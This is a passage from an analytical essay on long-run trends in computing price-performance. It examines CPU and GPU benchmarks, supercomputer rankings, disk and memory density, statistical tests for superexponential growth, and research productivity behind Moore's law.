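
The dates offer little support for the argument that acceleration happens through breaks, with each new type of hardware bringing faster growth. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, and the slowest post-war decade began soon after. The fastest decade came without any new type of hardware, and Nordhaus stresses that the gains of the last three decades in his data came from refining the same basic design. Only the move from mechanical to electronic machines produced an unmistakable jump, and one jump is weak evidence that another will follow.

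### Processors from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton used scores from SPEC, an industry body that times computers on real programs, and matched them to the prices of the computers' central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. SPEC has separate tests for integer arithmetic, as in file compression, and for floating-point arithmetic, as in weather forecasting. Each has a speed score, based on the time needed to finish one task, and a rate score, based on the number of tasks finished in a given time. A machine with many processor cores does well on rate but not necessarily on speed.

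For each of the four benchmarks they fitted a line that can bend in 2005 and 2015:

log₁₀(cost) = β₀ + β₁·year + β₂·max(0, year − 2005) + β₃·max(0, year − 2015)

The slope is β₁ before 2005, β₁ + β₂ until 2015, and β₁ + β₂ + β₃ afterwards. The tables multiply these slopes by 100 and label them per cent, which is easy to misread. The average fall of "19.5%" for 2000–2005 means that log₁₀ of the cost fell by an average of 0.195 a year, so each year a dollar bought 57% more computation (10^0.195 = 1.57).

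Converted in this way, the four-benchmark averages of 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 become yearly factors of 1.57, 1.23 and 1.03. The doubling times for each benchmark are as follows:

| Benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Integer, speed | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Floating-point, rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
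| Floating-point, speed | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose 15% a year |
| Average of all four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| Average without floating-point speed | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 7.7 years |

The 21-year doubling time is weak evidence that progress had almost stopped, because it depends on the one benchmark whose cost went up. Without that benchmark, computation per dollar grew by 9% a year. Even with all four benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 12 years to more than 90. The choice of benchmark matters even more over the full 22 years. The fitted slopes for that period imply a gain of about 15-fold for floating-point speed and 530-fold for integer rate.

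In the larger sample, which has no prices, chips' floating-point scores rose by 14% a year after 2015, so prices, or the selection of machines that had prices, must explain the rising cost. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI increased demand for chips with good floating-point performance, and that the pandemic and the chip shortage added to the problem from 2020, though the slowdown began earlier. Their method may also contribute, because they count the full price of each chip in a machine with several, which they think is probably too high, and additional chips may do little to speed up a single task.

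The price data have another weakness. One source is a series of archived pages from the benchmark site Passmark, and AI Impacts notes that a page saved in 2013 may list a chip from 2010 at a price that has since dropped. Coyle and Hampton match prices to the year a system became available, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

The results also depend on the choice of bend years. With bends in 2006, 2013 and 2017, the average doubling time is 2.0 years before 2006 and 2.4 years from 2006 to 2013. The cost then roughly stops falling for four years, after which the doubling time is 4.7 years. Grace (2017), of AI Impacts, observed the stall at the time, writing tentatively that price-performance looked slower than usual. Both versions give a total gain of about a hundredfold since 2000 and slower growth at the end than at the beginning, but they differ on how sharply growth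 slowed around 2005. In the paper's main results, the average rate more than halves in 2005. Its abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", which fits the second version better.

The drop from Nordhaus's 61% a year to Coyle and Hampton's first figure does not establish a slowdown, because the two studies are not directly comparable. On Nordhaus's logarithmic scale, Coyle and Hampton's 2000–2005 average is 45%, but the rate benchmarks alone give 59%, almost the same as his figure. He also priced whole computers, while they priced chips.

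### The end of power scaling

For decades, shrinking transistors made chips faster without increasing their power use. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Suppose every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage V, shrink by a factor of k. Its capacitance C also falls by k, and it can switch k times as often. The power it uses is proportional to C·V²·f, where f is the switching frequency, so power falls by a factor of k × k² ÷ k = k². The transistor's area also shrinks by k², so a chip of the same size can hold k² times as many transistors, each running k times as fast, and use no more power than before. With k = 1.4, the chip has about twice as many transistors, each 40% faster.

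This ended around 2004, because voltages could not fall much further without transistors leaking current while switched off. More transistors or higher frequencies now meant more heat, so clock speeds stalled. Nordhaus's median machine for 2000–2006 ran at 1.8 billion cycles a second. The processors in the world's fastest supercomputer run at 1.55 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

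Chipmakers put several cores on each chip instead. Growth in the SPEC integer speed score fell from 33% a year before 2005 to 17% afterwards. Growth in the integer rate score, which benefits from extra cores, rose from 32% to 42% a year and slowed only after 2015, to 20%. The slowdown therefore came ten years earlier for programs that cannot use many cores at once. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described pessimists who worried about this problem because programming for many cores had not been broadly successful.

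Power scaling is only part of the explanation. Throughput kept growing after 2005, but growth in throughput per dollar slowed sharply. If the 299 results with prices are representative of the 7,921 in the full integer-rate sample, the cost of the chips in a machine fell by about 26% a year before 2005 and rose by about 10% a year in the following decade. These figures are rough because the samples differ so much in size, but they suggest that a large part of the slowdown after 2005 came from prices.

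### How much weight to give a new kind of chip

GPUs do many simple calculations in parallel, so they suit work that splits into regular pieces and needs little access to memory, such as training neural networks. Using Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs, Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of a computation fell by 14.2 a year before 2015 and 8.1 a year after, in the same base-10 units. The time the cost took to halve rose from 2.1 to 3.7 years, so the decline slowed for GPUs as well, but far less than for CPUs.

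Combining the two kinds of chip requires knowing how much computing people do on each. Hampton (2023) acknowledges in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* that nobody has good figures for this, and so tries three assumptions. In the low-growth index, GPUs start at 1% of use in 2006 and their share grows by 10% a year, reaching about 5% at the end. In the high-growth index, the share grows by 30% a year and reaches about 50%. The third index takes the share from a ranking of supercomputers, where it reaches 45%.

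| Index | GPU share at the end | Doubling time 2005–2015 | Doubling time 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 0% | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| Low-growth | 5% | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| Supercomputer shares | 45% | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |
| High-growth | 50% | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |
| GPUs only | 100% | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

Computing slowed either drastically in 2015 or hardly at all, depending on the weights. With the alternative bends, the high-growth index doubles every 2.4 years in both 2006–2013 and 2017–2022 and barely grows in between, so its slowdown was temporary.

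The high-growth index also falls faster after 2015 than either of its component series, by 8.3 a year against 8.1 for GPUs and 1.4 for CPUs. An average with fixed weights could not fall faster than both, and an even split would fall by about 4.7 a year. The extra decline comes from shifting weight each year to the chips whose cost had already fallen further. Its size also depends on the starting point, because Coyle and Hampton set both series to 1 in January 2006, and a different starting ratio would make the switch look more or less valuable.

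People who moved their work from CPUs to GPUs got this extra gain, but those whose software cannot run on a GPU did not. For a laboratory that trains neural networks, the CPU series is probably irrelevant. A single index of the cost of computation has to average over these users, so its result depends on how they are weighted. The two series also measure performance differently, since the CPU scores come from real programs and the GPU figures are operations per second.

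Power limits GPUs too. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that their improvements have generally come with greater energy use and higher prices, unlike CPU improvements when Dennard scaling held.

Many firms now rent computing instead of buying it, so Coyle and Hampton also tracked the price of two popular types of Amazon cloud server. Adjusted for performance and inflation, prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the British market, and more slowly after that. This suggests that competition between sellers can lower the cost of a computation as much as engineering can.

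### Supercomputers

TOP500 has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. The series is consistent but leaves out price. Nordhaus found that the top machine improved from 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 to 280.6 trillion in November 2006, or 87% a year. He considered this faster than progress in smaller computers, but 87% is a compound annual rate, while his tables use logarithmic rates. On that scale, the top machine improved by 63% a year, about the same as the fall in the cost of a computation since 1995.

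The Chinese machine LineShine took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026, with a speed of 2.2 quintillion operations per second (TOP500, 2026). The top speed has therefore grown by an average of about 58% a year since 2006, and its doubling time has lengthened from 1.1 to 1.5 years. Because this average uses only the 2006 and 2026 speeds, it can't show when growth slowed.

They also overstate the improvement in the technology, because the machines have become much bigger. The fastest machine in 2006 had 131,072 processors, and LineShine has 13.8 million cores. The 7,800-fold gain in speed is the product of a roughly 105-fold increase in the number of cores and only a 75-fold increase in the speed of each one. LineShine is 21% faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but draws 42% more electricity.

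Dividing a supercomputer's performance by its price doesn't easily solve the problem. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* reports that Intel wrote off $300 million on its $500 million contract for the supercomputer Aurora after long delays. The write-off makes the machine look like a bargain. Supercomputers can also be poor value at list price. Nordhaus calculated that one IBM model from 2002 cost 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer from 2004.

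The latest lists show growth slowing after June 2026. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) reports that the 500 machines' combined speed rose from 8.21 quintillion operations per second in June 2024 to 14.99 quintillion in November 2025. It then rose by a quarter, to 18.73 quintillion, by June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026, gives both the November and June totals). In the next six months it grew by only 4.4%, and just 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest since the list began. The speed of the 500th machine had already been growing slowly, by about 13% a year since mid-2024.

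TOP500 attributes the low turnover to AI companies buying up memory and other components, not to slower technological progress, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Five large American firms owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they outbid everyone else for hardware, growth in the supercomputer series will slow and other buyers will pay more for a computation, even if chips keep improving as fast as before.

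## Statistical tests on six records of information technology

Nordhaus, Coyle and Hampton studied only calculation, and the growth rates they found rose and fell from decade to decade. Nagy and colleagues, then at the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems, studied information technology more generally. They tested data on storage, bandwidth and calculation, and rejected plain exponential growth in every test. This is the strongest published statistical evidence for acceleration, but the data end in the 2000s.

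### The data

The figures come from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who in 2006 compiled long histories of storing, moving and processing information. Each task has one series for performance and one for performance per dollar, in 2004 dollars.

| Task | Performance | Per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical discs |
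| Bandwidth | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | Million instructions per second | The same, per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each and judged all six roughly exponential.

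Like Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting points, those that beat everything before them, so they didn't have to track machines that set no record. The drawback is that a stall adds no points. Ten years without progress appear only as a gap between two records, which affects a fitted curve much less than ten yearly points at the same level would, and a stall after the last record doesn't appear at all.

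The six series also form three pairs, and the two series in each pair describe largely the same devices. "Six out of six" is therefore closer to three out of three independent tests.

### A curve with one more parameter

Koh and Magee's straight line has the form log y = α + βt, where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the line's level and slope. Nagy and colleagues add a shape parameter λ (lambda):

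log y(t) = (1/λ)·log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

The last term, ε, is the error. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the straight line, so exponential growth is a special case that a test can reject. With λ = 1, performance grows linearly, and any negative λ gives a hyperbola.

Differentiating the curve gives dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ), which is the equation from the first section with constant research effort and φ = 1 − λ. The doubling time changes by 0.693λ years per year. For example, the made-up hyperbola in the first section has λ = −0.2, so its doubling time starts at 13.9 years, falls by 0.139 years every year and reaches zero in year 100. For any negative λ, y becomes infinite at t = −(α + 1/λ)/β.

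The errors need as much care as the curve. An ordinary regression assumes that each point's error is independent of its neighbours', and Nagy and colleagues found that this assumption fails for all six series. They let the errors be correlated instead:

Cov(ε(t), ε(t′)) = σ²·exp(−|t − t′|/ρ)

Here σ² is the variance of the errors and ρ is the number of years over which the correlation fades. The errors should be correlated because a design that is far ahead of the trend passes its advantages on to its successors, so the next few records will probably be ahead of the trend too.

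Ignoring this correlation between errors overstates certainty because it counts the same information several times. Suppose a series has 100 yearly points and ρ is five years. The errors of adjacent points have a correlation of 0.82, and the series gives an estimate of its average level about as precise as one from ten independent points. An analyst who treated all 100 points as independent would report a margin of error about a third of the correct size, and might mistake a long run of points above the trend for curvature.

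Nagy and colleagues kept two of the usual assumptions, that errors are normally distributed and that their variance is constant. Constant variance is doubtful for records that run from punched cards to optical discs. If the oldest figures are the least reliable, the model gives them too much weight, and they have the most influence on whether the fitted curve bends.

### A derivation from waiting times

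An appendix to the paper offers a reason why performance might follow this curve. It treats unit cost, c = 1/y, as a function of F(t), the probability that an innovation has arrived by time t. It assumes that cost falls as F rises, that cost is never negative, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probabilities of independent technologies multiply, and only a logarithm turns products into sums, so c = −log F(t).

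Next, suppose an innovation needs many separate components and arrives when the last one is ready. For a large number of roughly independent components, the arrival date usually follows an extreme value distribution:

F(t) = exp[−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ)]

Substituting this into y = −1/log F(t) gives the fitted curve. If λ is negative, the distribution has a last possible date, by which every component is certain to be ready. On that date, cost reaches zero and performance becomes infinite.

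The argument shows that one mechanism could produce all three kinds of growth, since λ can be positive, zero or negative, but it gives no reason to expect a negative value. The link between cost and probability is also hard to justify, because it makes the price of a megabit depend on how surprising the timing of an invention was.

### Results

The estimate of λ was negative for all six series, and each 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Doubling times therefore shrank over the period covered, for both absolute performance and performance per dollar. Each fitted curve also reaches infinity at a finite date, but Nagy and colleagues write that the uncertainties are much too large to estimate these dates meaningfully.

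Rejecting the exponential doesn't establish the hyperbola, so the paper compares four laws: the exponential, the hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential with one trend break. The exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the two-piece exponential has six. Each count includes two parameters that describe the errors.

The two-piece exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola in all of the six series except bandwidth in absolute terms, even with the heavier penalty for its extra parameters. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. Nagy and colleagues consider the differences much too small to rank the three models.

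They also compared the two-piece exponential with the simple one, using a likelihood ratio test, and again rejected the simple exponential in all six cases. The ordinary version of this test rejects somewhat too often because it doesn't allow for the search through many possible break dates. If they used that version, a narrow rejection is weaker evidence, but the hyperbola's confidence intervals are also evidence against the simple exponential.

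### One break or steady acceleration

The two-piece exponential's good score matters for forecasting. If growth sped up once, decades ago, and has been steady since, a forecaster who assumes continued acceleration is extending a trend that has already ended.

In *What Next* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray gave different doubling times for different periods of computing. He estimated that performance per price doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960 and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985. Someone who mistook this pattern for a hyperbola could draw a straight line through the two doubling times, placed at the periods' midpoints, 1925 and 1970. That line falls by about 0.1 years per year (λ = −0.15) and reaches zero in 1992, seven years before Gray wrote.

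The speed of the fastest computers also fits a break better than steady acceleration. Denning (2017) finds that it grew by a factor of a trillion between 1965 and 2015, doubling about every 1.3 years, and that it follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot. A hyperbola with a nearby singularity would bend visibly on such a plot over fifty years.

The Koh and Magee data on computing per dollar add little evidence for the break Nordhaus found in the 1940s because, as AI Impacts notes, both collections draw largely on the same source, Hans Moravec. AI Impacts also describes a study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who used a different set of processor prices and found that growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years. Neither a hyperbola nor a two-piece exponential with one speed-up includes such a slowdown.

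A single cause, a change in the underlying technology, might explain the bend in several series. Storage starts with punched cards and calculation with mechanical machines, and both later switch to electronics or magnetism. Nagy and colleagues accept that abrupt shifts may have happened, but they do not interpret their estimated break dates as technological revolutions.

They also acknowledge the other weakness, that they fitted and judged every curve on the same data. They call such fits unreliable even with a penalty for extra parameters. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2012), they went on to test forecasts against later outcomes for many technologies.

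### What a date of infinity predicts

Three of the four researchers, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, defend the hyperbola against the objection that infinite performance is absurd. In *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), they argue that the date at which the curve reaches infinity is the latest the growth law can hold. They think Kurzweil dismissed the hyperbola because he misread it as a forecast of infinite knowledge. They take hyperbolic growth as evidence that the growth is unsustainable.

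This is a sensible reading of the mathematics, but it makes the hyperbola difficult to refute. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is so uncertain for these series that a slowdown in almost any year can be taken as the predicted change of regime. The claim can be tested only on the years before the change, when the doubling time should keep shrinking. Later data on disks, memory and networks show whether it did.

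### Disks

The density of hard disks, in bits per square inch, is the best documented of these records. According to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, IBM's first disk drive held 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956, and its 3330 model held 780,000 in 1971. By 2005 the figure was 100 billion, according to Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* (2005). The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* reports that it reached a trillion in 2014 and about 1.2 trillion in 2023.

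| Period | Growth in density | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 390-fold | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 1971–2005 | 128,000-fold | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 2005–2014 | 10-fold | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 2014–2023 | 1.2-fold | 2% | 34 years |

The last doubling time is imprecise, since rounding in the two endpoints could bring it down to about 23 years. Even so, the average doubling time lengthened in every period. If density had kept growing at its 1971–2005 rate, it would have reached about 50 terabits per square inch by 2023, about 40 times the actual figure. A hyperbola would have overestimated density by even more, because its growth rate would have risen from that level.

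The museum dates the slowdown to about 2010, when density growth fell to single digits after decades at around 40% a year. In 2014 a consortium of storage companies expected growth to recover to 30% a year, reaching 10 terabits per square inch and allowing 100-terabyte drives by 2025, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014). Khan (2025) estimates that density has improved 600-million-fold since the first drives, which implies 1.2 terabits per square inch, about an eighth of the roadmap's figure.

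Hard drive capacity grew faster than density. Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth* reports that the largest drives went from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021, while density stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch. Manufacturers had filled the drives with helium instead of air, which let them fit in more disks and slightly larger ones. Because the drive's case has a fixed size, they can't keep adding capacity this way for long.

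The growth rate depended on the choice of measure in the fast years too. *A review of High Performance Computing foundations for scientists* (2012) cites figures for 1995–2005 in which disk capacity grew more than 100-fold but read and write speed grew only about 10-fold. Capacity therefore doubled about every 1.5 years and speed about every three.

Two studies from 2013 describe the earlier growth as steady rather than accelerating. *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013) compares drives of 5 megabytes and 3 terabytes, 30 years apart, and gets a doubling time of 18 months. Two points can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down, and the paper's figures for the years between are advertised capacities from a source it calls unverifiable. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) has better evidence because it uses what particle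 physicists actually bought. The processing power that a million dollars could buy doubled about every 1.3 years over three decades, and disk storage came close to that rate. The paper could not rule out a marked slowdown from about 2010.

The storage series that Nagy and colleagues fitted measures bits per volume for the best technology of each period, which is slightly different from disk density. When disks stall, the series could therefore continue with another medium, most obviously flash memory, which stacks its cells in layers. The disk figures show that acceleration ended for the technology that dominated storage for decades, but they do not prove that it ended for storage as a whole.

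Density may also pick up again. In heat-assisted recording, a laser briefly warms the spot being written, which allows smaller bits. Slides by Trantham (2026), of the disk maker Seagate, chart products and laboratory demonstrations of up to 7 terabytes per disk. A 100-terabyte drive would still need 15 such disks.

### Memory, and a survey from 2014

Koh and Magee's storage series leaves out memory chips, which makes them a useful outside check. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber looked at them in a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They wrote it because readers of Kurzweil and similar books kept telling Muehlhauser that all information technology improves exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, examined five trends:

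| Trend | Finding in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Computations per dollar | Still exponential |
| Processor clock speed | Stopped growing exponentially in 2004 |
| DRAM (main memory) per dollar | Slowing |
| SRAM (fast memory, mostly inside processors) per dollar | Fell steeply in cost in 1980–1990, more slowly since |
| Disk storage per dollar | Exponential for about 30 years, then roughly flat after 2011 |

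None of the five was accelerating. A textbook by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson reports that DRAM chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled once. The doubling time thus rose from 1.5 years to two and then to four, whereas a superexponential law requires it to fall. *Trends in Computing* (2011), one person's record of purchases in Canada, gives a doubling time for memory per dollar of 53 months, plus or minus 19. That is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the textbook. The shortage of 2025–2026 has since made memory more expensive, more because of demand than engineering.

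The result in the first row of the table has held up least well. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data to 2014 with figures from hardware websites and saw no slowdown, but Coyle and Hampton later found that growth in processor performance per dollar had already slowed by 2014. Muehlhauser and Rieber warned that the trend might not last, because chips were running into limits on how many of their transistors could be powered at once.

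Their explanation for disks also needs revising. They attribute the flat prices to floods in Thailand, which destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. The floods did raise prices, but growth in density had already fallen to single digits by about 2010. The floods probably hid a technical slowdown that would have shown up in prices anyway.

The survey also clears up part of the dispute between Kurzweil and Tuomi. Kurzweil had accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology grows linearly, but Tuomi never claimed this, as Muehlhauser and Rieber point out. He denied that the trends were exponential in the strict sense, while Kurzweil used "exponential" loosely for any very fast growth. Muehlhauser and Rieber also found that Kurzweil's 2005 chart of clock speeds relied on an industry roadmap for 2001–2016, and that actual speeds fell well short of it, much as disk density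 later did.

### Bandwidth

The evidence for bandwidth is older and less clear. Gray thought in 1999 that the bandwidth in use had grown even faster than a 1995 forecast that it would triple every year. If he was right, the doubling time was under eight months, far shorter than for disks or processors at the time.

*Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of American prices in the 1990s, finds that bandwidth did not become significantly cheaper for most users in the second half of the decade, although the best optical equipment was improving rapidly per dollar. Koh and Magee's bandwidth series track the best cables, so they would reflect the improvement in equipment but not the lack of a significant fall in prices for most users.

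These figures all date from before the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and a few years of very rapid growth cannot show whether the doubling time kept shrinking afterwards. It clearly lengthened for disks and memory, but the question remains open for bandwidth.

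## Transistor density and the research effort behind it

While progress in disks and memory chips slowed, the number of transistors on a processor kept doubling about every two years. Economists have used this trend, probably the best-known steady exponential in technology, to show how much extra research such growth can require. As Tuomi complained, the name "Moore's law" covers several quantities. Four of them slowed at different times: transistors per chip, transistors per unit of area, the cost of a transistor, and speed.

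### Four quantities with one name

Moore's 1965 projection was for the chips with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 projection was for the most complex chips. In 1975 he expected the number of components per chip to double every year until about 1980 and every two years after that.

Transistor counts have closely followed the later version of Moore's law, which predicts a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on about 12 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. Between the two chips, the count doubled every 2.0 years, but density doubled only every 2.7 years because the H100 is about 68 times larger.

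That source of growth has nearly run out, because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once. Nvidia's largest GPUs have been close to this limit since 2017, so the transistor count of each piece of silicon, or die, now tracks density:

| Nvidia GPU | Year | Transistors per die | Doubling time since the previous GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 21 billion | |
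| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 2.2 years |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 3.6 years |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 104 billion | 5.3 years |
| Rubin | 2026 | 168 billion | 2.9 years |

Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin each join two large dies but count as one processor, which doubles the transistors per processor without making them smaller. Between 2020 and 2026, the number of transistors per die doubled every 3.7 years on average. The per-die figure for Rubin is half of Nvidia's total for the pair.

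The slowdown in density began earlier at Intel, which took from 2014 to 2019 to bring its next manufacturing process into volume production. That step raised density 2.7-fold, a doubling time of 3.5 years. Figures from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC show a sharper slowdown for a typical mix of circuits. Its N3E process of 2023 fits about 1.3 times as many transistors into an area as its 5-nanometre process of 2020, and its N2 process, in volume production since late 2025, adds about 15%. Together these steps raised density about 1.5-fold in five and a half years, a doubling time of more than nine years. Logic circuits shrank much more than this average, which helps GPUs, but N3E's memory cells are no smaller than those of the 5-nanometre process.

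Speed slowed first. Clock speeds stalled around 2004, when power scaling ended.

### The price of a transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon divided by the number of working transistors on it. If processing costs stay level and density doubles every 2.7 years, a transistor gets 23% cheaper each year. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), the economist Kenneth Flamm puts the historical decline at 20–30% a year.

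Sources disagree about how long that decline lasted. At an industry conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost of a transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Intel said for several years after 2012 that its costs per transistor were still falling, because its gains in density outweighed the higher cost of processing. A fall looks doubtful for the newest processes. Trade-press reports put the price of a finished N2 wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, at around $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre generation. With 15% more transistors per unit area, each transistor would cost about 30% more. These are reported prices and include TSMC's profit, so they are only a rough guide to its costs.

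Economists also disagree about how fast chip prices have fallen once quality is taken into account. The official US producer price index for microprocessors fell quickly in the 1990s and then almost levelled off. It tracks the price of each chip model over time, which works well if sellers cut the price of old models when better ones arrive. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2018) found that Intel largely stopped making such cuts during the 2000s. If a new chip is twice as fast and sells at the old chip's price, buyers get twice the speed per dollar, but the index misses the gain because neither model's price changes. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel instead estimated prices from measured performance and found that they were still falling by more than 40% a year in the years up to 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10%.

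Flamm accepts that the official index has problems, but he concludes from price, cost and quality data that improvement slowed. The two positions are partly compatible, because sticky prices can bias an index even when an industry is slowing, and the data behind the 40% figure end before Intel's long delay. Coyle and Hampton's later benchmarks also support a real slowdown.

### Counting the researchers

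Bloom and colleagues used the most favourable version of Moore's law, transistors per chip (which their abstract calls density), and asked how much research it took to keep the count growing. They set the count's growth rate at a constant 35% a year for 1971–2014, a logarithmic rate equivalent to doubling every two years. Research productivity is this rate divided by research effort, so when effort rises, productivity falls by the same factor.

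Research effort is measured here as the research and development (R&D) spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. One reason for this method is to allow for differences in talent. If firms hire less able researchers as they expand, and pay them less, spending rises by less than headcount.

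Effort measured this way rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor:

ln(18) ÷ 43 years = 0.067

or about 6.7% a year. The unrounded data give 6.8%, which halves research productivity every ten years.

The paper reports similar results elsewhere. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research, research effort on maize and soybeans rose about sixfold by a broad measure and more than 20-fold by a narrow one, but yields grew no faster. Most listed American companies also got less sales growth per researcher from one decade to the next, and a later replication found the same decline among firms in Germany and China. But research effort on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods while yields kept growing at the same rate, and some medical research became more productive before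 1990.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure technology with TFP. Research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 5.3% a year, which is slower than the 6.8% for chips. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### If effort stopped growing

The equation from the first section, dA/dt = k·R·A^φ, turns these figures into an estimate of φ. When effort grows at rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of n/(1 − φ). For chips, n is 6.8% and growth is 35%, so

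1 − φ = 0.068 ÷ 0.35 = 0.19

and φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, effort growth of 5.3% has gone with TFP growth of somewhat under 2% a year, which gives a φ of roughly −2. Research productivity has fallen faster in chips, yet chips are much the easier technology to improve. Their transistor counts have doubled more than 20 times since 1971, and each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before.

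Both estimates are based on the assumption that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. But teams may duplicate each other's work. If progress is therefore proportional to effort raised to the power of 0.75, the 18-fold rise in effort has the same effect as a rise of about ninefold without duplication. φ for chips then rises to about 0.85, which is still below 1.

A φ below 1 means that constant effort yields slowing growth. If research effort froze at a moment when the transistor count was growing by 35% a year, the count would follow (1 + 0.068t)^5.15, where t is the number of years since the freeze:

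| Years after the freeze | Doubling time | Transistors, effort frozen | Transistors, effort still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 14 | 33 |
| 20 | 4.7 years | 83 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 6.0 years | 310 | 36,000 |

Progress would continue, but the doubling time would lengthen by about seven weeks every year. Transistor counts from before the freeze would not show that this slowdown was coming.

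Research effort cannot grow by 6.8% a year forever. At that rate, in an economy growing by 3% a year, the share of income going to chip research would rise tenfold in about 60 years. According to the blog Nintil, there is only a remote danger that R&D as a whole will take up a large share of the economy. Chip research also starts from a small share, so poor returns are likely to make firms cut back long before the economy becomes unable to fund it.

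### Is constant percentage growth the right baseline?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017) objects to the question itself in *Must-Read*, commenting on an early draft in which research effort had risen 25-fold. He counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which make chips about 32 million times as dense. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far larger step than going from one to two, and he finds it odd that anyone is surprised it takes 25 times as many people. He thinks economists treat exponential growth as the default because exponential models are easy to write down.

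In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate that chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period. Research productivity therefore rose 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage.

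They also show that Bloom and colleagues choose the unit differently from case to case. For medicine, the paper counts years of life saved, an absolute gain, because life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line, yet the paper measures them by percentage growth. Choosing whichever unit makes past progress look steady keeps measured output nearly constant, so the estimate of research productivity depends almost entirely on the number of researchers.

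These criticisms hold against the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", but they do much less to weaken the claim a forecaster needs, which is that exponential growth has become harder to sustain. In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit and say that their finding is about exponential growth. They add that linear growth only strengthens their conclusion, because if exponentially rising effort produces only linear growth, exponential growth must be even harder to achieve.

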